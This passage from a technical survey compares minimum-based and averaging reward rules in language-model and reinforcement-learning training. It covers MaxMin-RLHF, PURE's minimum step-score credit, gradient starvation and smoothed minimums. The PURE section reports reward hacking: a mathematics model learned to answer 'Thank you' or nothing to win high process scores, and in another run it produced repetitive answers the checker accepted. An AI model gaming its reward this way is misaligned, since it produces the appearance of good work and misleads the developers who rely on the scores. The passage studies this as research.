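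Knowing the weights is not enough to find the policy, though. At $w = 0.5$, X and Y both have a weighted sum of 0.5, and an ordinary algorithm would return just one of them, which has a minimum of 0. Only a policy that randomises evenly between them achieves a minimum of 0.5. Park and colleagues show the same problem with the outcomes (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and solve it by adding a small bonus for randomness. Here, a bonus of strength $\alpha$ gives X and Y a probability of $1/(2 + e^{-0.1/\alpha})$ each, which approaches one half as $\alpha$ shrinks.

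Randomising never helps under the average of minimums, because a mix scores the average of its parts' scores and cannot beat the best part. It can be essential under the minimum of averages. A language model samples its answers, so it can represent an even mix of X and Y. If the operator deploys it to return only the most probable answer, users lose that mix and get either always X or always Y.

When the workings of the environment are unknown, Park and colleagues' algorithm alternates between training the agent on the current weighted sum and updating the weights. To update them, it tries about 20 slightly different sets of weights on copies of the agent's value estimates, fits a straight line to the results, and uses the slope to change the weights so that the best weighted sum falls. This moves weight from terms with high returns to those with low ones.

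The method was tested in a maze where an agent had limited time to collect one item of type 1 and three of type 2, which lay near different exits. The baselines were MDQN, which optimizes the average of minimums, and training on the average of the rewards.

| Method | Type 1 collected (of 1) | Type 2 collected (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 0.96 | 2.88 |
| Average of rewards | 0.76 | 2.56 |
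| MDQN | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Collecting everything is best under both criteria, so MDQN's low scores reflect difficulty in learning and are little evidence against its objective. The minimum stays at zero until the agent has found items of both types, which an untrained agent rarely does.

A simulated junction with heavier traffic from the north and south gave a clearer test. Each road's reward was the negative of its waiting time. The worst-served road averaged −1455 under the new algorithm, −1837 under MDQN and −2397 under the average of rewards. The learned weights were 0.43 for north, 0.30 for south, 0.15 for east and 0.12 for west. Without the weight updates, the gap between the roads widened again.

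Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the policy with the highest Nash product of average returns can also be computed when the environment is known. This policy gives each of $n$ parties at least $1/n$ of what they would get under the max-min policy. They also studied how much an agent loses while learning an unknown environment. Their bound on the loss for the minimum does not depend on the number of parties. The loss for the product can grow exponentially with that number, but much of this growth comes from the scale of the product, since $n$ returns over $H$ steps with rewards up to 1 can multiply to as much as $H^n$.

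More recent work extends both ideas. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* (2026) treats the choice of weights as a two-player game in which one player adjusts how often the agent practises each task. It proves that the procedure converges. *AETDICE* (2026) develops a way to train with nonlinear rules offline, using data recorded in advance.

### MaxMin-RLHF

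*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the minimum of averages to language models, using the preferences of different groups of people as the reward terms. The usual procedure pools everyone's comparisons and fits one reward model. If 80% of people hold one view and 20% the opposite, that model learns a blend dominated by the majority view.

The paper's impossibility result sets a lower bound on how much a group loses, measured by its own reward, when it gets the policy trained on the pooled reward instead of the best policy for that group. The bound rises as the group's preferences differ more from everyone else's and as its share of the data falls. The result applies to a single reward model that averages over people. It does not show that any single policy must fail a minority, and the paper's remedy is a single policy trained on several reward models.

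The algorithm first sorts people into groups by assigning each person to the reward model that best explains their choices, refitting the models, and repeating until the groups stop changing. It then trains the policy in rounds. In each round, it estimates the current policy's average reward under every group's model, finds the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy on that group's reward with PPO, keeping the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model.

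Because separately fitted reward models have no common zero, the identity of the "worst-off" group is partly arbitrary unless something fixes the levels.

In the first experiment, GPT-2 completed film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% preferred positive sentiment and 20% preferred brevity. Training on a single reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones.

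The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 stood in for human annotators. When the two groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70% accuracy. When that group was the minority, accuracy fell to 49% with a majority twice as large and to 42%, which is worse than guessing, with a majority ten times as large. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the win rates in per cent, first for the majority's preferences and then for the minority's.

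| Training | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1 / 45.1 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 56.0 / 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF scores 10 to 15 points higher for the minority than the 10:1 models do, and no lower for the majority. But its reward models came from an evenly split population, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. In that row, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiment is much stronger evidence that pooling hurts a small group than that the max-min step beats a balanced dataset.

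GPT-2 dates from 2019, and both models are far weaker than current ones, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since tried other rules for combining groups' reward models. In 2025, Kim and colleagues cited language-model training methods based on the Nash product and on α-fairness, a family of rules that includes the Nash product.

### Totals over a long episode

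Applying the rule to each episode's total is easy when an episode is a single scored answer, but hard when rewards accumulate over many steps. Standard reinforcement learning breaks a long task into pieces by treating the value of a state as the reward now plus the value of the next state. A minimum or product of totals doesn't split this way, because the value of the next reward depends on what the agent has already collected.

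Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) give an example in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. An agent has collected (10, 0) and can choose between a further (0, 10) and a further (5, 5). They score totals with a Gini rule, which here puts weight 0.8 on the lower total and 0.2 on the higher. Looking only at future rewards, the agent would take (5, 5), which scores 5, over (0, 10), which scores 2. Counting past rewards, it should take (0, 10), because the resulting total of (10, 10) scores 10, while (5, 5) would lead to (15, 5), which scores 7. Scoring by the plain minimum instead of the Gini rule leads to the same choice in each case.

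An agent that ignores its history can do very badly. In a task from Fan and colleagues, one of $n$ people, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The agent must then choose one person to leave out while the others receive 1 each. If it leaves out the person who received the first reward, everyone ends with 1. A stationary policy uses only the current state, which doesn't show who that person was, so it makes the right choice with probability $1/n$. Any other choice leaves someone with 0, so the policy's average Nash welfare (the geometric mean of the totals) and average minimum are both $1/n$ instead of 1.

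Under the minimum of averages, the agent needs no memory in this task. If it leaves out a person at random, everyone's average total is 1, the best possible score. In general, average returns depend only on how often the policy takes each action in each state, so a stationary policy can always achieve the best minimum of averages if it is allowed to randomise. A deterministic policy can achieve the best average of minimums, but it may need memory.

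Memory also makes the average of minimums hard to compute. Fan and colleagues' hardness proof for Nash welfare uses a task in which items are handed out one at a time. The task involves no chance, and with $m$ items and $n$ people it can be described by a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. But finding the best policy would mean dividing indivisible items to get the highest Nash product, and unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to that maximum.

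Finding the best policy is hard even when there are only two people and they agree on what each item is worth. Both the product and the minimum are then highest when the two piles are as equal in value as possible, so finding the best policy also settles whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum, which is an NP-complete problem. If only average totals matter, the problem is easy, because the agent can toss a coin for each item, which on average is like splitting the item in half.

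Fan and colleagues use an approximation called Welfare Q-Learning. For each action, the agent estimates the future total of each reward term separately, adds what it has collected so far, and picks the action whose combined totals give the highest welfare. The estimates converge, but the resulting policy may not be optimal. In a simulated taxi service and a resource-collecting game, the method achieved higher Nash welfare than fixed weights, switching between policies trained for one term each, or the same agent without memory. Learning slowed as the number of terms grew.

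Siddique and colleagues combined memory with randomness and trained one network for many different preference weights. They tested three versions on managing two endangered species, collecting resources, and choosing advertisements for seven products. In the species task, adding memory raised the Gini score, and adding randomness raised it further. The propositions are weaker than these experimental results. They show only that policies with memory or randomness do at least as well as policies without, which is true by definition because an agent can ignore its memory and set its probabilities to 0 or 1. The algorithms work only with discrete actions.

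A language model conditions on everything it has written so far, so it can in principle track what it has already achieved in an episode. It usually has no such record across separate conversations, so it can balance the terms across them only on average.

### The lowest-scoring reasoning step

The minimum can also be taken over the steps of one answer, instead of over several terms or over several scorers of the same quality (a defence against scorer error). Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained models on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores every step of the reasoning. The standard approach credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their alternative, PURE, maximises an average of minimums, namely the average over answers of $\min(r_1, \dots, r_n)$, where $r_i$ is the score of step $i$.

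One of their training examples shows the difference. The answer had nine steps, and the first three only planned the solution. The first mistake came in step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit, sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
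| Credit, minimum | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0 | 0 |

Under the sum, the planning steps receive large positive credit even though the answer is wrong, and the correct step 4 receives negative credit because of the mistakes after it. The model learns to plan but not to solve problems. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this as compensation, in which a few high-scoring steps make up for incorrect ones. Under the minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score and later steps get nothing, so planning earns no credit unless the rest of the solution is correct.

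The implementation replaces each score by

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and leaves the rest of the training code, including the sum, unchanged. As $T$ approaches 0, only the lowest score survives. At the value used in training, $T = 0.1$, step 7 in the example would carry about 82% of the weight.

When process scores were summed, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, its average over five benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. Using the minimum score instead raised the average to 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from rewarding correct final answers, and took about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks. Combining the process scores with answer checks on a tenth of the problems gave 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain over answer checks alone came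 from the AMC23 benchmark, where the score rose from 60% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, the combination averaged 46.0%, compared with 45.3% for answer checks alone. For two other base models, the combination beat answer checks by 3 to 4 points overall.

The minimum delayed reward hacking but did not end it. When process scores were the only reward, the model learned by update 270 to reply with "Thank you" or nothing. The process reward model rated these replies highly because it scores each step without accounting for the missing solution. Checking some final answers prevented this. In another run with such checks and doubled process scores, the model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker marked correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

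*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit to individual steps, lists PURE among a growing number of alternatives. Some later work keeps the sum but limits its influence. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained video-editing agents on a process reward added to a reward for the result. With a fixed weight on the process reward, the agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, but the average score on three types of task was 0.568, barely above the 0.559 from rewarding results alone.

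PURE is encouraging for worst-case rules, but the minimum suits reasoning steps better than it suits separate reward terms. One model scores all the steps on the same scale, whereas honesty and safety scorers seldom share one. A single wrong step can also invalidate a whole proof, so the lowest step score is a good indicator of the answer's worth, but a low helpfulness score doesn't make an honest answer false.

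In other respects, a minimum over steps is riskier than one over terms. The developer fixes the number of terms, but the model chooses how many steps to write. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, so short answers are safer for the model. The minimum also penalizes a mistake that the model later corrects as much as one it leaves uncorrected, although correcting mistakes is a large part of good reasoning.

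## Why terms above the minimum stop being trained

Under maximin only the lowest term counts, and the derivative of a minimum with respect to any higher term is zero. The higher terms can therefore go without a training signal even when they could still improve. This is called starvation, and how much harm it does depends on what happens to those terms while they receive no signal.

### The gradient of a minimum

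Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the model's average score on term $k$ when its parameters are $\theta$. Maximin applied to these averages seeks to raise

$$f(\theta) = \min_k J_k(\theta).$$

Suppose there are two terms, with $J_1 = 0.3$ and $J_2 = 0.8$. A small enough change to the parameters moves both averages only slightly, so term 1 stays the lowest and $f$ equals $J_1$ everywhere near the current parameters. The two functions therefore have the same gradient there:

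$$\nabla f = \nabla J_1 = 1\cdot\nabla J_1 + 0\cdot\nabla J_2.$$

Term 2 gets a weight of exactly zero. It would get the same weight if it stood at 0.31 instead of 0.8.

This argument fails when two terms tie for lowest, because a small change in one direction makes term 1 the lowest and a small change in another makes term 2 the lowest. The minimum has no gradient at the tie, so an algorithm must use a subgradient instead. Any weighted average of the tied terms' gradients is a subgradient, and a term above the tie still gets no weight. *Identification of Active Subfunctions in Finite-Max Minimisation via a Smooth Reformulation* (Ras, Tam and Uteda, 2024) gives this rule for the maximum of several convex losses, which is the same problem with the signs reversed.

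Ordinary GRPO training on the average of minimums never differentiates the minimum, because the policy gradient needs only the reward of each output. Terms above the minimum still go untrained, but which terms those are depends on the output. Two answers to the same prompt that score (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.5) both get a reward of 0.3 and the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the better one. Helpfulness may then be the lowest term on one prompt and go untrained on the next, whereas under the minimum of averages, a term whose average is above the lowest goes untrained on every prompt.

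### A worked trajectory

Suppose each update on one term raises its score by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.05, as might happen when a model becomes slightly less helpful as it learns to be more careful. If the scores start at 0.3 and 0.8 and each update trains the lower term, they change as follows.

| Step | Term 1 | Term 2 | Trained next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 1 |
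| 2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1 |

The gap of 0.5 shrinks by 0.15 per step, so the terms would meet at 0.633 after 3.33 steps if fractional steps were possible. The fourth step overshoots, and the updates then alternate between the terms. Each pair of updates raises both terms by 0.05, so the minimum now rises by 0.025 per step on average, down from 0.1 at first. Term 2 loses a quarter of its score by step 4 and doesn't return to 0.80 until step 9.

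Giving both terms equal weight in every update would raise each by 0.025 per step, reaching (0.50, 1.00) after eight steps. The total would be 1.50, the same as for (0.80, 0.70) in the table, but the minimum would be 0.50 instead of 0.70, so neglecting term 2 gave the better result by maximin's own standard.

The two terms in this example can keep rising together until the model reaches the Pareto front, where a gain on one requires a loss on the other. Suppose that a gain of 0.1 on one term then lowers the other by 0.1. An update from (0.60, 0.65) leads to (0.70, 0.55), and the next one leads back to (0.60, 0.65). The minimum alternates between 0.60 and 0.55 for as long as training lasts, even though the model could score 0.625 on both terms. Updates of 0.01 would bring the minimum to 0.62 and keep it there, but covering any given distance would take ten times as many updates.

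### The weights at the optimum

At the best compromise of (0.625, 0.625), both terms matter equally, yet an update on the lowest term always puts all the weight on one of them. The right weights come from the same constraints as in the linear program for the minimum of averages, $J_k(\theta) \ge c$ with $c$ as high as possible. At an optimum (under standard regularity conditions), the weights $w_k \ge 0$ on these constraints satisfy

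$$\sum_k w_k = 1, \qquad \sum_k w_k \nabla J_k = 0, \qquad w_k\,(J_k - c) = 0 \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The weights sum to 1 because raising $c$ tightens every constraint by the same amount. The weighted gradients cancel because otherwise a small change to the parameters would raise the minimum further. The condition on the right, known as complementary slackness, forces $w_k$ to be zero whenever $J_k$ is above $c$. So only binding terms can have positive weights, though some binding terms may also have zero weight.

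Adding a small bonus to every score on term $k$ would raise the best achievable minimum by about $w_k$ times the bonus. In the example, where the terms trade one for one and each has a weight of ½, a bonus of 0.02 on one term raises the best achievable minimum by 0.01, so the model can reach 0.635 on both. A bonus on a term that is already above the minimum does not raise the minimum.

Ras and colleagues show why the weights have to be right with an example that minimises the larger of two losses, $(x+1)^2$ and $(x-1)^2$. The minimum is at $x = 0$, where both losses equal 1. With weights of (1, 0), the weighted loss at that point is also 1, but minimising it would move the learner to $x = -1$, where the other loss is 4. Only weights of (½, ½) keep the learner at zero. A method that always trains the worst term can use only (1, 0) or (0, 1), so it can't settle at the optimum. It can only approximate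 equal weights by spending half of its updates on each term.

### Oscillation and slow convergence

Park, Vlaski and Hanzo (2025), in *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization*, studied this behaviour in small synthetic problems with exact gradients. (This is not the Park who wrote about the max-min method for traffic lights.) In one with two objectives and three parameters, the subgradient method oscillated around the solution.

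Park, Vlaski and Hanzo varied the number of objectives in a problem with 100 parameters. For each method, they searched for the best step size and counted the updates needed to come within 0.01 of a target. The target was the best value the subgradient method reached at any step size. The subgradient method scaled poorly as objectives were added, while their own method and an earlier one that also uses every gradient scaled well. They attribute the subgradient method's slowness mainly to ignoring the gradients of inactive objectives, those that do not currently set the maximum.

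The number of terms could affect how quickly the minimum rises. Suppose ten terms are tied at 0.5 and do not conflict. Training only the lowest term takes ten updates to raise the minimum to 0.6, because each update raises only one term. An update that used all ten gradients could raise all ten terms at once.

Their alternative minimises the average loss while requiring all losses to be equal once multiplied by chosen preference weights. It gives each objective a second weight that grows while its loss is above the average and shrinks while it is below, and it adds a penalty for unequal losses. The method is *primal-dual* because it updates the model's parameters (the primal variables) and these second weights (the dual variables) side by side. In the two-objective problem, it moved quickly to the Pareto front and then along it to the point where the losses were equal.

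Each update takes more computation than a subgradient step because the method needs the gradient of every objective. Policy-gradient training mostly avoids this extra work. The scorers have already rated every output on every term, so a developer can combine the terms' advantages into one number per output and compute a single gradient. The requirement that the terms be equal is a bigger problem. If one term cannot rise above 0.35 and another is at 0.9, the method can settle only where both are at 0.35, so it would lower the second score for no benefit.

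Optimisation theory also gives a price for the kink itself. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, compare the number of steps needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value when the objectives are convex:

| Objective | Steps needed | Order of magnitude at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| With kinks, by subgradients | $O(1/\varepsilon^2)$ | 10,000 |
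| Smooth, by gradient descent | $O(1/\varepsilon)$ | 100 |

The notation leaves out constants, so the right-hand column shows only how the two compare. Halving the error takes four times as many steps with a kink and twice as many without one. *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the same limit for max-min reinforcement learning as an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps of a subgradient method.

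The difference comes from the size of the gradient near the solution. On a smooth function, the gradient shrinks towards zero as the model approaches the optimum, so the steps shrink too. Near a kink, where two terms tie for lowest, the lowest term's gradient keeps its full size, so a fixed step overshoots. The algorithm has to reduce its step size on a schedule, which slows all later progress. A subgradient step can even lower the minimum, as the step from (0.60, 0.65) to (0.70, 0.55) lowered it from 0.60 to 0.55.

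These rates are worst cases for convex problems with exact gradients, whereas training a language model is a non-convex problem with gradients estimated from samples. Sampling noise alone limits ordinary stochastic gradient descent to an error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, even on smooth convex functions. Removing the kink is therefore unlikely to make training a hundred times faster. The oscillation is a more serious concern, because it results from training one term at a time and doesn't depend on convexity.

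### Good enough, drifting or blocked

A term that is no longer being trained may already be good enough, may be getting worse, or may stay untrained because the lowest term cannot improve. The gradient is the same in all three cases, but a developer wants only the first.

The minimum gives no weight to a term above the lowest one, whether or not that term is good enough. If safety is at 0.4, helpfulness gets zero weight at 0.95, where most developers would be content to leave it alone for a while, but also at 0.45. Setting a target for each term makes explicit what counts as good enough. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Task Sampling* gives each task a target return and trains on the gap, $g_i = \max(J_i^{\text{ref}} - J_i, 0)$, which is zero once the agent reaches the target. The method, DRATS, trains the agent most on the tasks with the largest gaps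 but keeps some training on every task.

Experiments with DRATS show the benefit of concentrating practice on a hard task. Across six tasks in which simulated bodies had to learn to move, DRATS was the only method that solved the two hardest, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. It spent 40 to 70% of its practice on the ant for the first 50 million time steps. The other methods spent about 30% on the ant for most of training and made no progress on it.

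Drift begins when updates that raise the lowest term also lower other terms. In the worked trajectory, term 2 fell from 0.80 to 0.60, and no update opposed the fall. The process eventually corrects itself, because a term that falls far enough becomes the lowest and gets all the weight. Until then, no update keeps the term from falling to the current minimum.

The same study observed drift in a baseline called Hard First, which concentrates on the unsolved tasks with the lowest returns and moves on from a task once the agent's return on it passes a threshold. In a set of ten tasks for a robot arm, performance on a solved task collapsed after the switch, even though every task kept at least 2.5% of the practice. The agent had to relearn the task, so the learning curves show repeated peaks and dips. A decline is easier to notice with reward terms than with tasks, because every output gets a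 score on every term, but noticing it does not stop it unless the update uses the score.

The problem is worst when the lowest term has reached a ceiling. Suppose the safety score cannot exceed 0.35, perhaps because the scorer never rates this kind of answer higher, and helpfulness is at 0.5 but could reach 0.9. Once safety reaches 0.35, its gradient is zero and helpfulness has no weight, so the whole update is zero. With safety at 0.35, any helpfulness score from 0.35 to 0.9 gives the same minimum, so all these outcomes count as optimal.

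With GRPO, the result may be worse than no change. If scorer noise makes the safety scores of different outputs vary between 0.349 and 0.351, the algorithm divides by that tiny spread and turns the noise into advantages of ordinary size. The model then keeps changing in random directions, and nothing stops helpfulness from falling to 0.35.

The same problem arises in worst-group training, which minimises the loss of the group a model serves worst. *M²FGB* (2025), on fairness between subgroups, notes that this group's loss may already be as low as the available data allow. Mislabelled data have a similar effect, and methods that adapt their weights to the losses are vulnerable to it, according to *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024).

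Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, examine this problem in medicine, where patients have had different tests. If a group's tests are poor predictors of the outcome, its loss will be high however well the model learns. They prove that, within the same population, a group with additional tests has a best achievable loss no higher than that of the group without them, provided its model can ignore the extra tests. Ordinary worst-group training may therefore keep focusing on a group whose loss it cannot reduce. The researchers instead subtract each group's best achievable loss from its current loss and train on the difference, called the *excess loss*.

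The subtraction doesn't affect training on an average, because it only shifts the objective by a constant, but in a worst-case rule it can change which group counts as the worst. The full system lowered the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods. However, it also uses a new way of sharing information between groups, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

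The equivalent for reward terms would be to measure each term's shortfall from its own ceiling. Safety at 0.34 with a ceiling of 0.35 is only 0.01 short, while helpfulness at 0.5 with a ceiling of 0.9 is 0.4 short, so helpfulness becomes the binding term. Training can then improve helpfulness, but a safety score of 0.34 counts as nearly perfect. If 0.35 is the best the model can do on safety, the developer may have a stronger reason to withhold the model than to improve its helpfulness.

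A ceiling is also hard to tell from slow learning. In the DRATS experiments, a method that favoured tasks with fast progress gave the humanoid task little practice because its learning curve was nearly flat, although the agent was far from solving it. A developer who saw the ant task's flat curve under the other methods might have concluded that the agent had reached its limit, when it only needed more practice.

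### When every output has the same minimum

Starvation can remove the training signal from an entire group of sampled outputs. Suppose GRPO samples four answers to a prompt and two scorers rate them as follows.

| Output | Term 1 | Term 2 | Minimum | Advantage, minimum | Advantage, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | +1.26 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.29 |
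| 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | +0.48 |

Every minimum equals the group's mean of 0, so every advantage is zero. The answers range from 0.2 to 0.9 on the second term, and the model learns nothing from this. Training on the term with the lowest average would not help, since that is term 1 and all of its scores are the same. (A product with its zero points at 0 has the same problem.)

If output 1 scores 0.1 on term 1 instead of 0, the minimums become 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. The update then pushes the model towards output 1, which has the worst score on term 2, and equally away from the other three outputs, including the one that scores 0.9 on term 2.

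Groups without any signal are common even with a single reward. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28 to 45% of training batches had no usable signal when models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were trained on mathematics with a pass/fail reward. The loss curves did not show this problem. Across 245 training runs, the rate of collapse early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which affect both collapse and accuracy, so this does not prove that collapse lowered accuracy.

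Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, offer more direct evidence. If a model passes a given prompt with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ outputs in a group get the same reward is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

In one run with groups of four on school mathematics problems, 69% of 800 logged groups gave no gradient. Training with groups of four raised accuracy only from 25.5% to 28.4%, whereas accuracy reached 81.7% with groups of eight.

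Taking a minimum over several pass/fail terms makes the problem much worse, because an output gets a 1 only if it passes all of them. If there are three terms and an output passes each independently with probability ½, it passes all three with probability ⅛. The table applies the formula to the minimum and gives the chance that a group provides no signal.

| Outputs per group | One term alone | Sum of three terms | Minimum of three terms |
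|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 4.0% | 58.6% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| 16 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 11.8% |

Adding pass/fail terms to a minimum gives outputs fewer ways to differ, whereas adding terms to a sum gives them more. Real rates are probably higher than these because prompts vary in difficulty. Nie and colleagues prove that this variation can only raise the rate above the one calculated from the average pass probability. With groups of two, they measured a rate of 90%, compared with a calculated 56%.

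Larger groups and finer scores both help. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a method for training AI agents, recommends rewarding partial success and choosing tasks that the model completes about 30 to 60% of the time.

Nie and colleagues propose replacing the group's mean with a fixed reference, so that a correct answer always gets +1 and a wrong one −1. In groups of four, accuracy rose to 73.8%. The fixed reference restores a gradient for a single pass/fail reward, but under a minimum rule it would still not train the terms above the minimum, because all four outputs in the example would get −1 whether they scored 0.2 or 0.9 on the second term.

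### Other meanings of "gradient starvation"

The term "gradient starvation" predates its use for GRPO and originally meant something different. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it to describe how frequent features in the data slow the learning of rare ones. A feature here is a pattern in the input, such as a colour or a shape, that helps a network classify it. Mohammad Pezeshki and his co-authors developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020).

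Their theory concerns a network trained with a single loss, cross-entropy, which is standard for classification. An example the network already classifies correctly and confidently contributes very little to the gradient. If one feature is easy to learn and suffices for most examples, those examples soon contribute little, and too little gradient is left for learning the other features. Formally, feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if making $i$ stronger reduces the trained network's response to $j$.

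In their simplest demonstration, a small network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them by a narrow margin, the network used only the horizontal position, although the vertical position was also informative.

Under maximin, a reward term gets no gradient when another term scores lower, because the lowest term takes all the weight. The cause is nearly the opposite in gradient starvation, where a network fails to learn a feature because another feature has already left little error to correct. Pezeshki et al. address gradient starvation by penalising large network outputs, which leaves more examples contributing to the gradient, but this kind of penalty gives no weight to reward terms above the minimum.

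While safety is the binding term, a network may learn the easiest feature that the safety scorer rewards, such as including a standard warning. Little gradient would then remain for learning what makes an answer safe.

### Whether starvation is a flaw

A defender of maximin can argue that starvation is part of what the rule means, not a defect. Anyone who judges an outcome by its lowest term has no reason to use an update on a higher one. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) presents this as an advantage, since min-max training makes results worse for one group only if that improves them for the worst-off group. One of its algorithms simply draws an example from the group with the worst results and takes a gradient step on it.

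The reply is right about the fall from 0.80 to 0.60 in the worked trajectory. Over the same period, the minimum doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. A developer who considers that a bad trade disagrees with maximin itself and should choose a different rule rather than look for a better optimiser.

The argument that a loss in a higher term always helps the lowest one is less convincing when the lowest term has reached a ceiling. If safety is stuck at 0.35, letting helpfulness drop from 0.9 to 0.35 benefits nothing, yet the minimum stays the same. Maximin therefore needs a tie-break to rule out such losses, and leximin has one. Many people who favour maximin probably want leximin, and for them, failing to train the higher terms when the lowest is at its ceiling is an error.

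The reply also treats two separate claims as one. The first is that the best model is the one with the highest minimum, and the second is that every update should train only the lowest term. The DRATS experiments count against the second claim even if one accepts the first, because they show that training a term above the minimum can be the quickest way to raise the minimum. In a set of four small mazes, Hard First learned slowly with a shared network because it neglected the easy mazes, where the agent could have learned skills useful in the hardest one. DRATS favoured the hardest mazes but kept training on the others, and solved all four sooner.

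## Smoothed minimums and weights that adapt during training

Training can favour the lowest term without ignoring the others. A developer can replace the minimum with a smooth function that gives every term some weight, or keep a weighted sum and let the algorithm gradually shift weight towards the terms that are doing badly.

### The log-sum-exp minimum

The standard smoothed minimum of the scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$ is

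$$m_\mu(r) = -\mu \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-r_i/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number, the temperature. If the lowest score is $m$, the sum is at least $e^{-m/\mu}$ and at most $n$ times that, so $m_\mu$ lies between $m - \mu \log n$ and $m$. With three terms and $\mu = 0.1$, it is never more than 0.11 below the true minimum.

The derivative with respect to a score gives the weight on that term:

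$$w_i = \frac{\partial m_\mu}{\partial r_i} = \frac{e^{-r_i/\mu}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/\mu}}$$

These softmax weights are all positive and add up to 1. For output A, which scores 0.9 on helpfulness, 0.9 on honesty and 0.3 on safety, they are:

| Temperature | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 18.8% | 62.4% |

At a temperature of 0.1, safety gets about 400 times the weight of either other term, so starvation is nearly as severe as under the plain minimum. At 0.5 the other terms get a useful share, but compensation returns with it. The smoothed minimums of the three outputs are:

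| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.300 | **0.490** | 0.483 |
| 0.5 | 0.064 | 0.051 | **0.101** |

At a temperature of 0.5, output A beats output B even though A's safety score is half of B's. The right temperature also depends on the scale of the scores. If every score were ten times as large, the temperature would have to be ten times as high to give the same weights.

GRPO never differentiates the reward, so a smoothed minimum helps by breaking ties. With smoothing at 0.1, the four answers that all scored 0 on one term and 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7 on the other no longer tie. Their rewards differ by at most 0.013, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages become −1.73, +0.62, +0.50 and +0.61. The model now learns to avoid the worst answer, though it barely distinguishes among the other three.

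### What smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation guarantees

Tchebycheff scalarisation is an old method in multi-objective optimisation that minimises the largest weighted distance from an ideal point. Lin and colleagues smooth it with the same formula, written for losses instead of scores:

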